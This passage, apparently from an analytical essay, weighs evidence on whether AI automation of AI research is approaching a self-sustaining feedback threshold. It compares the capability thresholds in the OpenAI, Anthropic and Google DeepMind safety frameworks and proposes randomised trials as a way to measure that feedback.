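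Their first version gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing power. The second version, which counts experiments near the size of the newest models, gives −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

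The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. Neither result would change if the true ratio was different but constant, but both could change if it drifted over the decade. The assumption is a particular problem for the second version, which holds training compute fixed. That fixes research compute too, so the estimate reflects only how headcount varied. The headcounts also include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites.

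Evidence on returns is no firmer. Whitfill and Wu describe earlier estimates for software, by Ege Erdil and others, as mixed. Even if AI does all the research and computing power isn't a bottleneck, only some of the estimates allow an explosion.

### How near is the threshold?

The best evidence that the threshold is near is that feedback has strengthened with successive models. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. METR's finding that Anthropic's index scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before also supports this, and algorithmic progress may have sped up even more. At the growth rates above, algorithms used to supply about 40 per cent of progress on the index and training compute the rest. If the growth of training compute hasn't sped up, as METR is confident it hasn't, algorithms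 would have to improve about three times as fast as before to explain the 1.9-fold increase.

This acceleration is compatible with a reproduction number below 1. The threshold applies to growth with outside inputs held fixed, but companies have kept adding staff, chips and agents. To separate the effect of self-improvement from the effect of these additions, METR would need to know how much of the acceleration would have occurred without them.

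AI models have solved problems in research mathematics that had defeated specialists, which is another reason to expect stronger feedback. But a computer can check a proof, and much of AI research has no such check. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI will lag in abilities such as research vision and taste. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while recent progress on Epoch's index comes more from advanced mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's because coding and agent skills matter more for a feedback loop. Those skills are also the easiest to train and test, so Anthropic's index could overstate progress in the rest of research.

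In an Anthropic experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

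Limited computing power is the main reason to expect the feedback to weaken. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company had also given them more computing power. It warns that computing power may become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks ease. METR saw no sign that Anthropic would hit a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that view, which changed several times during the study.

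Slow training cycles look like a weaker objection than they did. Three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026, so a new one can become available for research every month or two. But some may have shared pretraining, which takes longer to repeat.

Forecasters disagree widely, as the evidence would suggest. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute, which combines hardware and algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of prediction, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is about whether AI will have this ability, so it could come true even if the reproduction number is still below 1.

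### What the safety frameworks measure

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each call for stronger safeguards when AI reaches certain levels of capability in AI research. The table gives the thresholds in their 2025 versions.

| Company | Threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | As useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Ability |
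| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | Ability or speed |
| Anthropic, lower | Can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Ability |
| Anthropic, upper | Dramatic acceleration of progress | Speed |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Speed |
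| Google DeepMind, automation | Can replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost | Ability |

None of the six measures the strength of feedback. OpenAI's requirement that a fivefold speed-up last for several months comes closest, because it excludes a brief spurt. But a tool that made research five times as fast and never improved again would meet it. It's also possible that a company with a reproduction number of 1.1 and slow research would meet none of them.

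Speed and ability are both hard to judge in practice. Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). It was less confident in this judgement than before because its models had begun to reach the top scores on the most concrete tests. Less than three months later, METR's Ajeya Cotra read the new evidence as showing that Anthropic had passed its upper threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that it was hard to say how much AI was speeding up research and promised a company report on where it stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). There is still no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive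 Self Improvement Initiative*.

Estimating a feedback threshold would instead require measuring how much more research the same people get done, with the same computing power, when they switch to a better model. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for randomised trials of this kind. A trial of two models one point apart would have to distinguish a 9 per cent gain from a 15 per cent gain, and METR's second trial was far too imprecise for that. With models five points apart, the same rates compound to gains of about 54 and 101 per cent, which are much easier to distinguish. Such a trial might also avoid METR's recruitment problem, because developers who refuse to work without AI might agree to work with last year's model.
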